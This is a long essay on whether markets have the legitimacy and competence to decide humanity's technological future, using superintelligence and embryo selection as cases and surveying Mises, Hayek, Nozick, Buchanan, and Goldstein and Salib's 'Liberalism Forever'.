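# Whether markets should decide humanity's long-term technological future, and whose preferences they would represent

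## What it means for a market to choose a technology for everyone

Most new technologies reach people through markets. Investors fund a company, the company makes a product, and customers decide whether to buy it. No vote or central office determines which products succeed. This *market mechanism* provokes little argument for ordinary products, since a person who dislikes electric toothbrushes need not buy one. But a *transformative technology*, such as the steam engine or electricity, changes the lives of nearly everyone, including people who never buy it. Economists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether buying, selling and investing are a legitimate way to decide which transformative technologies get built, and about whose preferences the outcome represents. Two current cases drive the disagreement: the genetic selection of children and the building of machines that outthink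 people. Either could change what kinds of minds exist, and who holds power, for a very long time.

In an interview broadcast by the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). The clip spread again on social media in November 2026, and an opinion article on Townhall, a conservative American site, replied that nobody should have elected the two men. It argued that they already answer to the free market and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build.

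### How a market selects a technology

A market's "choice" of technology is the combined result of many smaller choices, and nobody chooses that result as a whole. The order in which people make the smaller choices matters. Suppose one group of engineers wants to build software that helps care workers take on more skilled tasks, and another wants to build a machine that does the care worker's job.

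Investors act before any customer does. They estimate what each product would sell for, how many people would buy it and how soon, and they fund the one with the better expected return. At this stage, customers' preferences count only as guesses in investors' forecasts. Such guesses can change quickly. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* put Anthropic's worth at $183 billion in November 2025, and by February 2026 the company put it at $380 billion, Rogelberg reports. If investors favour the care machine, its makers can hire the best engineers and build it.

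Next come the buyers, who here are care homes, not the residents or the care workers. Much of the AI market is similar, and businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025. If care homes buy the machine, rival firms see that it is worth copying. Copies lower the price, and homes that had held back now face competitors with lower costs. Sellers are under similar pressure. Amodei has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which Anthropic's safety work makes harder to bear. The economist Anton Korinek gives a reason to expect the least scrupulous firm to set the pace. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he observes that people differ in what they consider wrong, so whoever has the fewest qualms about a profitable activity is the most likely to take it up.

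Meanwhile, the software for care workers gets no funding. Its engineers take other jobs, and nobody learns to make it cheaply. Five years later, a care home that would have preferred it can't buy it, and customers never had the chance to choose or reject it.

Still, the process reveals a lot of information. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that much of the information an economy needs is knowledge that people have but could not put into words, and that they reveal it when they choose among real products at real prices. Korinek uses eggs as an example. If enough shoppers want eggs from hens that live in humane conditions, farmers will supply them. But shoppers can act only on what they know about the hens, and many things people care about are never for sale.

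### Where governments already step in

Governments shape this process at several points, including by paying for early research that investors consider too far from a sale. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies present their own mission, draws on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that public investment substantially produced the internet, GPS, touchscreens and the research behind deep learning, while private firms took almost all of the commercial benefit. The study argues that AI companies now present advanced AI as a private achievement and treat that as giving them the right to govern it.

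Governments are also large customers, and they can stop buying. After Anthropic set limits on how the US government could use its technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. CBS News' *Full interview* explains that this designation restricts military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. US export controls on advanced AI chips take some foreign buyers out of the market. Legislators can also use taxes and subsidies, and Korinek would use both to steer inventors towards technologies that raise the value of human work.

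Federal oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is voluntary on paper in the United States. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly withholds any power to license models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).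 Nobody can formally enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Federal researchers crash-test cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. The federal centre that assesses AI models, by contrast, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on AI models that month. The bill, which went to committee, would require developers to show covered models to the National Security Agency before release, and would generally allow release only if they followed the agency's recommendations.

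Company executives still make most of the decisions about what to build and when to release it. Investors and customers put pressure on them, as do officials, who use their existing powers over purchasing, trade and consumer protection. Amodei has called this arrangement "very strange". In September 2026, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said he would accept some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, but not control by a single government, which could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

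### Do markets choose well?

Cooper had asked about the right to decide. Most of the Townhall article is instead about competence. It argues that voters cannot foresee the future and that competition punishes firms that guess badly. It also makes a claim about representation, that purchases show what people want even when their stated opinions differ. Somebody can accept any one of these claims and deny the others, so it helps to consider the questions separately.

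Economists have worked longest on whether markets choose well. Their usual standard is *Pareto efficiency*, which a situation meets when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Suppose two children swap an apple for a banana and both are happier. Their lunch is Pareto efficient once no remaining swap would please one without disappointing the other. A lunch in which one child has all the food and wants to keep it is also Pareto efficient, so a Pareto efficient outcome can be grossly unfair.

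A theorem holds that competitive markets reach efficient outcomes under idealised conditions. Korinek points out that it covers the distribution of existing goods but not technological progress, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a free market to direct inventors to the inventions society most needs. This seems to me the most important technical point in the debate, and market enthusiasts often overlook it.

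Even for existing goods, the theorem fails where there are *externalities*, costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A driver who joins a crowded road delays everyone behind without compensating them. An inventor whose idea helps a hundred other firms may collect nothing from them. Korinek mentions a factory whose pollution does more harm than its output is worth. The factory can still make a profit because it doesn't have to pay the people who breathe the smoke.

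In a *collective action problem*, people's individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off than a joint choice would. Parents drive their children to school because traffic makes the walk dangerous, and most of that traffic is other parents doing the same. No single family can fix this by walking. Amodei described the same kind of problem when CBS asked whether the United States should slow AI development if China would not, and called it "the toughest dilemma".

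### Whose preferences do they count?

A market measures *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give for something. That amount depends on both how much they want it and how much money they have. In a downpour, a lawyer might pay £40 for the last umbrella in the shop to protect a new suit, while a cleaner with a fever and a long walk home can offer only £6. The shop sells to the lawyer. The sale is efficient in the economist's sense, but it would be odd to infer that the lawyer needed the umbrella more.

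Defenders of markets concede this. Goldstein and Salib note that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so an outcome can be efficient in wealth terms but still fall short on welfare. They would correct this with taxes and transfers. People who do not buy at all are a harder case. The care workers in the invented example have strong views about the care machine, but those views reach its makers only if the workers own care homes or shares.

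### Who has the right to decide?

*Legitimacy* is the right to make a decision that binds others, whether or not the decision is wise. A neighbour has no right to repaint someone's front door without asking, even if the owner turns out to love the colour. A town council that commissions an ugly statue after a proper vote has made a bad decision, but a legitimate one.

Philosophers separate legitimacy from justice too, though they disagree about whether each can exist without the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Philip Pettit holds that a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a state can be either one without the other. John Rawls thought that legitimate institutions could be unjust but that just ones were always legitimate.

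The philosopher A. John Simmons gives an example that applies directly to markets. A business may be efficient, generous and useful, and treat its willing clients impeccably, but this does not give it a right to have any particular person as a client. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) applies the same reasoning to states. A state's virtues may show that it is a good thing to have, but its right to rule a given person has to come from its actual dealings with that person, above all from consent. Joseph Raz, by contrast, held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people follow the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. On that view, good performance is a large part of what makes authority rightful.

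Social scientists often use "legitimacy" differently, to mean the belief among the governed that power is rightful. Abiri (2026) follows this usage in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis if people did not recognise anyone's right to set its rules. This belief helps predict whether people will cooperate, but it is a weak test of whether power is rightful. As Simmons argues, if belief were the test, a government could make itself legitimate by indoctrination.

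*Authorisation* is the act of giving someone the right to decide for you, as when a person signs a power of attorney. John Locke thought that political communities rest on a similar act, in which individuals transfer to a government an authority that each of them already had. Telling people about a decision is different from being authorised by them to make it. Anthropic publishes the principles that it trains Claude to follow, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that such transparency is not democratic authorisation, however thoughtful the document.

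An ordinary seller does not need authorisation from people who choose not to buy, because they can avoid the product, but declining to buy a transformative technology does not let people avoid it. The main dispute is whether its makers therefore exercise something like rule over non-buyers or merely do what every successful inventor has done.

### Two cases

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait such as height, the risk of heart disease or performance on intelligence tests by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. Companies already sell such predictions. Each family makes its own purchase, and the child most affected has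 no say in it. The effect on everyone else depends on how many families buy. If a large share of parents selected for the same trait, they would change the population that other people's children grow up among and compete with. Part of what each family buys might be an advantage over other families, which shrinks as those families buy it too.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Its builders expect enormous benefits, and Amodei cites medical cures as a reason not to ban it. He has also written that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. Market incentives favor building it. Korinek expects superintelligence to be perhaps the most profitable invention ever, and its builders would collect much of the money and fame, while everyone would share the harm if they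 lost control of it. From its own point of view, a team might reasonably accept a small chance of catastrophe, but these chances add up across teams. If 200 teams each ran an independent risk of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, even though each team's own risk seemed small to it. Competition makes this worse, because a team that slows down to be careful may lose the rewards to one that does not.

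### Four positions

Some people, including one writing in Townhall, hold that market choice needs no further authority, because buyers and competitors already discipline firms and a vote on each invention would stop progress. Others, such as Goldstein and Salib, would keep markets at the centre and rely on democratic law to correct their failures, now and in the far future. A third group says that the people affected must authorise the decision. Steven Boykey Sidley, for example, argues in a Daily Maverick column that the public has a legitimate claim on how a system is governed when it shapes billions of lives. A fourth group gives priority to the choices of future people and worries most about *lock-in*, the fixing of values or control in a way that later generations cannot undo. *The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt, 2023) gives one reason for this concern, arguing that liberals who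 value freedom should value it in the far future too.

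## The case that market choice needs no further authority

Cooper's question to Amodei, "who elected you", assumes that the head of an AI company holds a sort of office that nobody gave him. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises would have disagreed. In *Human Action* (1949, online at the Mises Institute), he argues that customers elect the people who run businesses and re-elect them every day.

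### Buyers in command

Mises compares the economy to a ship steered by entrepreneurs, with the consumer as captain. If a shoemaker produces shoes that nobody wants, he loses money, and eventually someone else runs the factory. Firms that don't sell directly to the public face the same pressure, because shops look for the cheapest suppliers, and those suppliers have to do the same with their own. Owners are therefore like trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit and can lose the job. According to Econlib, the economist W. H. Hutt popularised the term *consumer sovereignty* in the 1930s for the claim that buyers ultimately direct production through what they purchase.

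Mises also thought that buying serves minorities better than voting does. The losing side in an election gets a government it opposed, but in a market, publishers print philosophy and lyric poetry for the few as well as detective stories for the many, and bakers make bread for people on special diets. Other writers had called the market a democracy in which every penny is a ballot. Mises preferred to say that a democratic constitution tries to give citizens the same control over government that they already have over markets as consumers.

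The Italian legal scholar Bruno Leoni was harsher about majority rule. Leoni (1991), in *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, points out that people who lose a vote get something they do not want and must pay for it as if they had wanted it. A small group can also buy a majority. Suppose that 10 voters out of 100 would gain $100 between them from a project that costs every voter $1. They refund the dollar to 41 others in return for their votes, and the project passes. Each of the 10 has spent $5.10 to gain $10, and the remaining 49 have paid a dollar each for nothing. (Leoni's text gives 40, apparently a slip.)

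The economist Donald Boudreaux concludes that a majority should never override free exchange. He argues that everyone who takes part in an exchange has agreed to it, and that unanimous consent is more inclusive than the consent of just over half the voters.

As Caplan (2007) explains in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Mises still valued elections as a way to replace rulers without civil war. He did not think democracy produced better policies than dictatorship, because he believed that even dictators had to follow public opinion or face revolution. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin, who forced Soviet farmers into collectives against most farmers' wishes and stayed in power. A farmer who rebelled alone would have achieved little at great personal risk.

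### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Friedrich Hayek, a younger economist from the same Austrian school, was more interested in how anyone could know what to produce. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he imagines that a source of tin disappears, or that someone finds a profitable new use for tin. In either case the price rises, so manufacturers across the world use less tin or switch to something else, and few of them need to know why it has become scarce. To do as well, a planning office would have to collect what every manufacturer knows about its own machines, stocks and customers, much of which changes daily.

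In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", Hayek extended the argument to things that nobody knows yet. A race is worth holding because nobody knows who will win, and he thought competition between firms was useful for the same reason. This is a serious objection to letting a committee pick technologies, because a committee choosing between the care machine and the software for care workers would be guessing at what firms could find out by selling both. In that example, though, investors funded only one of them, so the two products never competed.

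### Just steps and just outcomes

Mises and Hayek defend markets largely by their results. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks only how people got what they have. In his theory, a person's holdings are just if people first acquired them fairly and then passed them on by voluntary exchange or gift. If someone stole or cheated along the way, justice requires correcting the wrong.

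In Nozick's best-known example, everyone starts with whatever share the reader considers fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The new distribution is very unequal, but Nozick sees no injustice in it, since the spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. To preserve the original distribution, a government would have to keep interfering with how people use their property.

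Nozick also denied that being affected by a decision gives someone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. He took a similar approach to genetics, proposing a "genetic supermarket" in which parents would choose their children's traits within certain moral limits.

### How buying differs from voting

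The American economist James Buchanan, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on political decisions, compared buying and voting more carefully than Mises had. Buchanan (1954) lists six differences in *Vote et marché*, the French translation of "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market".

A buyer knows what she will get for her money, while a voter, however well informed, cannot know which option will win. The buyer also bears the consequences of her own choice, whereas a voter can stay at home and let others decide, and she suffers no identifiable loss for choosing badly. Buchanan put this more strongly half a century later, writing in 2005 that after a collective choice "no identified individual is responsible" for the result (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013).

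Markets also let people choose a little more of one thing and a little less of another, whereas voters usually have to pick one option and reject the rest. Voting is therefore more coercive, because people who vote for the losing side have to live with the winner, while nobody overrules a purchase. Buchanan qualifies this for goods that firms cannot make in small quantities. If too few people buy a newspaper, it closes, and the remaining readers are rather like outvoted citizens. He still thinks their position is different, because they got the paper each time they paid for it.

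The other two differences are less favorable to markets. A shopper takes the world as given, but a voter knows that she is choosing for everyone and may rank the options differently. Buchanan mentions a man who votes for Prohibition while still visiting his bootlegger, and another who puts up a billboard but would vote to ban billboards, including his own. Neither is being inconsistent, which weakens Townhall's case for trusting purchases over stated opinions. On Buchanan's account, both can be sincere answers to different questions. A parent might pay to select a taller child because other parents were doing it, and also vote to ban the practice.

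The last difference is power, since votes are equal and incomes are not. Buchanan insists that a poor buyer lacks power, not freedom, because nobody stops her from using the means she has. But he says the distribution of power can make the market unacceptable, and often does. In his view, people have to vote on whether to redistribute, and on whether to settle a particular matter by buying or by voting. So the most careful comparison in this tradition does not support the claim that market choice needs no further authority, because Buchanan leaves it to voters to decide whether the market should settle the future of a technology.

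### Innovation without permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer applies these ideas to technology policy. He argues that people should be free to try out new technologies by default. Anyone who wants to stop an invention should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and officials can deal with most problems as they appear. Thierer opposes the precautionary principle, which in its strong forms requires inventors to prove that their products are safe, because he thinks that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes.

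Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, is much less guarded. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) repeats Hayek's argument about knowledge and adds that a sale takes place only if both sides benefit. It cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep about 2% of the value their technologies create and the rest goes to society. Andreessen also writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. The language is excessive, but people who never buy a technology can indeed lose when it arrives late, and they rarely learn what they missed.

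The Townhall writer expects that putting inventions to a vote would stop progress, because fear tends to outweigh everything else. The article quotes the line often attributed to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses, to show how poorly people anticipate the future. The writer accepts that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent, but holds that an economy depends on competence.

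This is a good argument against holding a referendum on every invention, but hardly anyone proposes that. With medicines, for example, voters elect legislators, who set up an agency to test drugs and decide which to approve. And if nobody can see the future, investors cannot see it any better than voters. Hayek has a stronger reply to that problem, because on his account firms need to be able to try things and fail, which does not require foresight.

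### Did consumers elect the rich?

Mises concedes that rich people cast more votes in his daily election, but replies that this inequality "is itself the outcome of a previous voting process". In a pure market economy, he argues, people become rich by giving consumers what they want, and they stay rich only by continuing to do so. He opposed any cap on large fortunes for the same reason. In Econlib's *Confiscation and Redistribution*, he argues that if the United States had introduced such a cap fifty years earlier, the new industries that supplied ordinary people would have stayed much smaller.

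That describes some fortunes well, including those of founders whose products millions of people chose to buy. It is less convincing for heirs. In a 1956 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Mises admits that an heir enjoys "a certain advantage" but says that he must keep adapting his inheritance to the market. He thought the heir to a railway empire had faced harder problems than someone starting from scratch in trucking. In an essay on the Mises Institute site, he adds that each generation of a family usually has only one or two members able to run a big business, so a family that wants to stay rich has to put them in charge.

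At most, this shows that heirs can lose their money. If voters could dismiss a hereditary mayor for incompetence, that would not mean they had elected him. An heir today can also own a small slice of thousands of companies through an index fund, which takes no commercial talent. Inheritance is too large a source of wealth to treat as a minor exception. The economists Facundo Alvaredo, Bertrand Garbinti and Thomas Piketty estimated in 2017 that it accounted for 50–60% of private wealth in Europe around 2010.

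Consumers also did not choose where people were born, which strongly affects how much they can spend. In "Global Inequality of Opportunity" (2015), the economist Branko Milanovic divided each country's population into a hundred groups by household income. A country's average income and how unequally that income was shared accounted for more than half of the variation in income among these groups worldwide. A nurse in Malawi may work as hard as a nurse in Norway and please her patients just as much, but she has a fraction of the money to spend.

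Mises could answer that governments cause much of this by restricting migration and trade, and that his claim was about a pure market economy. But a claim about a pure market economy does not cover the people now funding AI and embryo selection, because they made or inherited their money in the actual economy. Mises himself says that where governments intervene heavily, many people can get rich through graft and bribery.

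Another defence, from Econlib, is that although someone with ten times the income has ten times the influence on the market, people of modest means are so numerous that together they outspend the rich. That may explain the success of Walmart and professional wrestling in the United States, but it is not true of the world as a whole. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of adults received 52% of all income and the poorest half 8.5%. Wealth was even more concentrated, and it matters more than income when investors decide what to fund.

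Other defenders of markets do not rely on Mises's comparison of markets to elections. Hayek thought that market rewards depended on luck as well as skill and often failed to match merit. For Nozick, an heir is entitled to a fortune because the parent was free to give it away, whatever consumers think of the heir. But his theory also has difficulty justifying existing wealth, some of which goes back to conquest and slavery. Nozick acknowledged this and allowed that past injustices might be serious enough to justify a more extensive state for a time.

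The idea that owners are trustees is also in tension with the idea that they are simply owners. The Mises Institute's *Monopoly and Competition*, apparently by Mises's follower Murray Rothbard, criticizes Hutt for treating consumers' sovereignty sometimes as a necessary fact and sometimes as an ideal that producers can violate. If the head of an AI company is a trustee, the public can ask whether he has served it well. He can do what he likes with his property if he is only an owner, but then he can't also claim that the public put him there.

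### Monopoly and secret recipes

Mises allows one exception to the supremacy of consumers, which is monopoly pricing. Suppose a power cut leaves a city dependent on candles and the price goes up. Shops that sell their whole stock at the new price are still serving their customers. If they agree to hold some candles back so that they can charge even more, they are charging a monopoly price, which *Human Action* describes as an infringement of "the democracy of the market". Mises blames most monopolies on government tariffs, licences and patents.

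The exception matters a great deal for new technology. Mises calls the knowledge of how to make something a "recipe". Any number of people can use a recipe without using it up, so it has a price only if someone restricts it by patent or secrecy. He concludes that any price for using a recipe is a monopoly price. An AI company that keeps its methods secret and sells access to its models is charging partly for computing power and partly for a recipe. Competition limits how much it can charge, and Mises did not think that having only a few competitors was a problem in itself. Even so, by his own definition, its customers are not fully in command.

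Abolishing patents and secrecy would not solve this. As Mises says later in the book, inventors would then pay for expensive experiments whose results everyone else could use for free, and technological progress would probably slow seriously. So either inventors charge monopoly prices, or they earn only what a head start allows and many give up. Mises's argument is therefore much weaker for inventions, which the dispute over AI and embryo selection is about, than for goods like shoes and bread, where nobody controls the recipe.

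### People outside the exchange

Boudreaux's argument starts with the consent of the people in an exchange but ends with the consent of "the full polity". The two are the same only if the exchange affects nobody else. That is roughly true when a family buys bread, but when a company sells employers a system that replaces a whole profession, the members of that profession have not agreed to the sale.

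Defenders of markets can reply that losing out to a competitor is not an injury. If a second bakery opens in a street, the first one loses customers, but no economy could work if the first baker could veto the second. Nozick makes a similar point with his Chamberlain example, in which people who stayed at home still have everything they had before. The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered in 1977 that the value of a person's share depends on what other people hold. If richer buyers push the price of a house up to £600,000, a family with £300,000 that could once afford it no longer can, even though nobody has taken any of the family's money.

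Mises accepts in *Human Action* that owners' calculations are "manifestly defective" when a considerable part of the cost of a business falls on other people. He blames this on gaps in the law, not on private property. Many governments once excused factories and railways from paying for smoke, noise and accidents because they wanted industry to grow, and he thought the remedy was to make owners liable. Nozick similarly proposed judging a polluting activity by whether the people who benefit from it could afford to compensate those it harms.

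Liability works well for accidents such as a lorry knocking down a garden wall, where the victim can sue and the culprit can pay. Anthropic, valued at $380 billion in February 2026, could not pay for a disaster that caused several trillion dollars of damage. Once the damage exceeded what the company could pay, any more would cost its shareholders nothing. If an AI disaster killed most people, few would be left to bring a claim. Liability law also needs legislators to write it and judges to enforce it, and their authority does not come from the market.

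Both Mises's election and Hayek's process of discovery depend on people being able to correct their mistakes. Mises stresses that consumers can revoke their decisions every day. An investor who backs a bad product loses his money, and usually the product disappears. But he loses the money only after it has funded the product. If the product were a superintelligence that its makers could not control, their bankruptcy would come too late to help anyone. Thierer accepts that precaution is justified where the likely harm is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But people disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and who should bear the burden of proof.

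The Townhall writer says democracy belongs in deciding "who holds power and how far that power reaches". That principle leaves electric toothbrushes to the market. But the builders of a machine that could outthink every government might be deciding who holds power, so the writer has apparently conceded, without noticing, that democracy may have a role there too.

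## The case for markets governed by democratic law

The Townhall writer would let democracy decide who holds power and leave inventions to the market. Goldstein and Salib would also have elected governments correct markets when they fail. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that this arrangement, with markets still deciding what gets made, will remain the best one when people and machines have spread across space.

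Supporters of markets governed by democratic law are responding to philosophers and AI researchers who think a few early mistakes could ruin humanity's future. They point out that Karl Marx made a similar forecast. He noticed real trends, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of capital, and concluded that capitalism would end in crisis. Instead, wages rose and voters built welfare states. Nobody at the time could have guessed that the successors of coal miners would include ultrasound technicians, but markets and governments kept adjusting, so nobody needed to.

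The example is less comforting than they suggest. Most British men could not vote until 1884, so several generations of mill workers died before democracy did much to help them. Indian weavers, whose trade British mills undercut, had no vote in Britain.

### Checking the old arguments

Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions are most likely to lead to good outcomes. They do not describe an ideal future, since reasonable people disagree about what it would contain. They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy, identify what each one assumes, and check whether advanced AI, the settlement of space or explosive economic growth would make the assumptions false. They use the name "long-term liberalism" for a claim about welfare, though Schmidt had already used it for a view based on the freedom of future people.

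Their first argument for markets is Hayek's argument about knowledge. AI seems to threaten it, because a planning office with a powerful enough computer might handle all the facts that prices now summarise. They reply that someone has to get the information out of people before a computer can combine it. A woman looking for a flat may not know what a shorter commute is worth to her until she has to choose between two real flats at different rents. On a stronger version of the argument, the commute has no definite value to her until she chooses. This is a good reply to a planner who relies on questionnaires, but it is weaker against an AI that has followed her choices for years and can predict the next one.

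### Two theorems

The second argument is that markets allocate goods efficiently, and it relies on two theorems. The first, which Korinek discusses, is that competitive markets reach Pareto efficient outcomes under ideal conditions. The second is that, under somewhat stricter conditions, trading will lead to any chosen efficient outcome, however equal, if wealth is first distributed in the right way.

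In the earlier example, one child has all the food at lunch. A teacher who dislikes this can share out the food and let the children swap, without having to decide who eats what. A boy who hates bananas can still trade his away.

Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient outcome can fall short on welfare. Because of the second theorem, they would correct it with transfers rather than by rationing goods or fixing prices. They add that even a benevolent superintelligent planner could not improve on a market without failures, because transfers followed by trade could reach any efficient outcome the planner prefers.

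But the theorem requires transfers that do not depend on anything people can change. A tax on earnings doesn't qualify, because it gives people a reason to earn less. In theory, a government could tax people on their ability to earn, but it has no way to observe that. Britain tried something close to a pure lump-sum tax in 1990, when the poll tax charged most adults in a district the same amount whatever their income. It provoked riots and lasted three years. Governments therefore have to give up some efficiency to get more equality, and the theorems do not determine how much they should give up.

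The theorems do not cover new inventions, so Goldstein and Salib need their third and briefest argument, that markets foster innovation. Firms that innovate earn profits and displace firms that stagnate. Research on economic growth suggests that new ideas are the main reason living standards rise. This supports having plenty of invention, but it doesn't show that profit selects the right inventions, since the care machine and the software for care workers would both count as innovation.

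### First come, first served in space

If markets worked perfectly, transfers could solve the remaining problems. Goldstein and Salib examine four ways markets might fall short, starting with monopoly. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that whoever first reaches resources in space will keep them indefinitely, a rule MacAskill calls "seizers keepers".

Goldstein and Salib are not very worried that early leads will turn into lasting dominance. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. They argue that owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and that an owner who holds out for too high a price encourages others to invent a substitute. If a company remains dominant anyway, governments can break it up.

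They also think the alternatives are worse. If everyone owned an asteroid in common, nobody would have much reason to invest in it. If eight billion people each owned a sliver, a mining company would have to make a deal with every one of them, and the last owners could demand a fortune. Clear, medium-sized plots avoid both problems, even if the first arrivals get them. In a podcast interview in July 2026, Goldstein and Salib also discussed why auctions might be better than equal shares. They doubted that anyone could monopolise energy in space, since newcomers could always add more.

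Rockefeller is an awkward example, however, because he kept his shares in the successor companies after the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and became even richer as the shares rose in value. Trade can move a resource to a better user, but the first owner is still paid for it. First-come ownership might therefore be efficient and still decide who is rich for a very long time. Substitutes are also less of a threat to owners of energy than they were to owners of whale oil, which kerosene replaced, because energy has no substitute.

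For the same reason, it matters whether plots in space are auctioned or go to whoever reaches them first. The buyer at an auction pays for the plot, and the seller could share the money among everyone, whereas the winner of a race pays only for the rocket. But it is unclear who could hold an auction, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space.

### Bargaining over harm

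Externalities and transaction costs, the second and third failures, are closely connected. Goldstein and Salib follow the economist Ronald Coase in treating an externality as a bargain that people failed to make. Suppose a workshop's noise does £200 of harm to a neighbour, and a silencer costs £120. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the workshop will buy the silencer. If the workshop has a right to make noise, the neighbour will gain by paying for the silencer himself. The silencer gets fitted either way, provided that transaction costs are low.

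Bargaining is rarely easy when a factory pollutes the air of a million people. AI might make it easier by checking quality, detecting fraud and negotiating on people's behalf. It might also measure harms well enough for governments to tax them accurately. Some economists imagine a "Coasean singularity", in which people bargain away every inefficiency and the main remaining question is who starts with what.

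In the example, which of the two is £120 poorer depends on whether there is a right to make noise. If there is and the neighbour does not have £120, the noise continues, even though it may be making him ill.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that externalities seldom affect everybody. A car crash harms people nearby, while the effects that reach the whole world are more often good ones, such as scientific discoveries. That is true of most products, but an uncontrolled superintelligence or an engineered pandemic could harm everybody. Nobody could bargain with all the people at risk, some of whom are not yet born.

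The last failure is that investors care little about people who will live long after them. Goldstein and Salib hope that much longer lives would help, because someone who expects to be alive in a thousand years has a selfish interest in what the world will be like then. They admit that such a person might invest mainly in things that benefit only himself, though new technology would probably benefit others too. Longer lives may eventually help, but the people now investing in AI and embryo selection expect to live only for decades.

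### What voters can do that buyers cannot

Governments have to correct these failures, so Goldstein and Salib need reasons to expect governments to do so. The two give little weight to the familiar claim that large electorates pool scattered knowledge, because future tools may make individual forecasts so accurate that pooling adds little.

They rely more on *selectorate theory*, a model from political science that assumes leaders simply want to stay in power. To stay in power, a leader must satisfy a winning coalition, which might be just over half the nobles in a monarchy or just over half the voters in a democracy. Suppose a country has a million voters and its leader has £100 million to spend. He can build a water system worth £300 to each voter, or he can give the money to his supporters.

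If the leader needs the support of only 1,000 generals, he can pay them £100,000 each, which they will value more than the water system. If he needs 500,001 voters, the same money comes to about £200 each, and the water system wins him more support. The water system becomes the better choice at about 333,000 supporters. The leader is equally selfish in both cases, but in a democracy the cheapest way to keep his job is to provide something that everybody can use.

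Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI or space travel would change this. But the leader leaves foreigners out of his calculation, because he would lose no votes if the water system dried up a river in the next country.

Democracy also makes promises believable. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor threaten to revolt and the rich offer to share their wealth. The poor refuse because they expect the rich to stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because ordinary voters then set the tax rate, and the rich could take the vote back only through a coup or with very broad agreement.

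Elections also let people correct mistakes. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losing side accepts this because it may win next time. Goldstein and Salib expect this way of correcting mistakes to become more valuable in a less predictable world, where a dictator might live for centuries. It works only for mistakes that people survive and can still reverse, although Goldstein and Salib are less worried about lock-in than many of the writers they criticise.

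### Will the transfers happen?

In the July interview, Goldstein and Salib treated inequality as a rather boring problem, since taxes and transfers can solve it. They opposed special taxes on AI, such as a tax on computing power. Economists usually object to such taxes because they discourage firms from using something productive.

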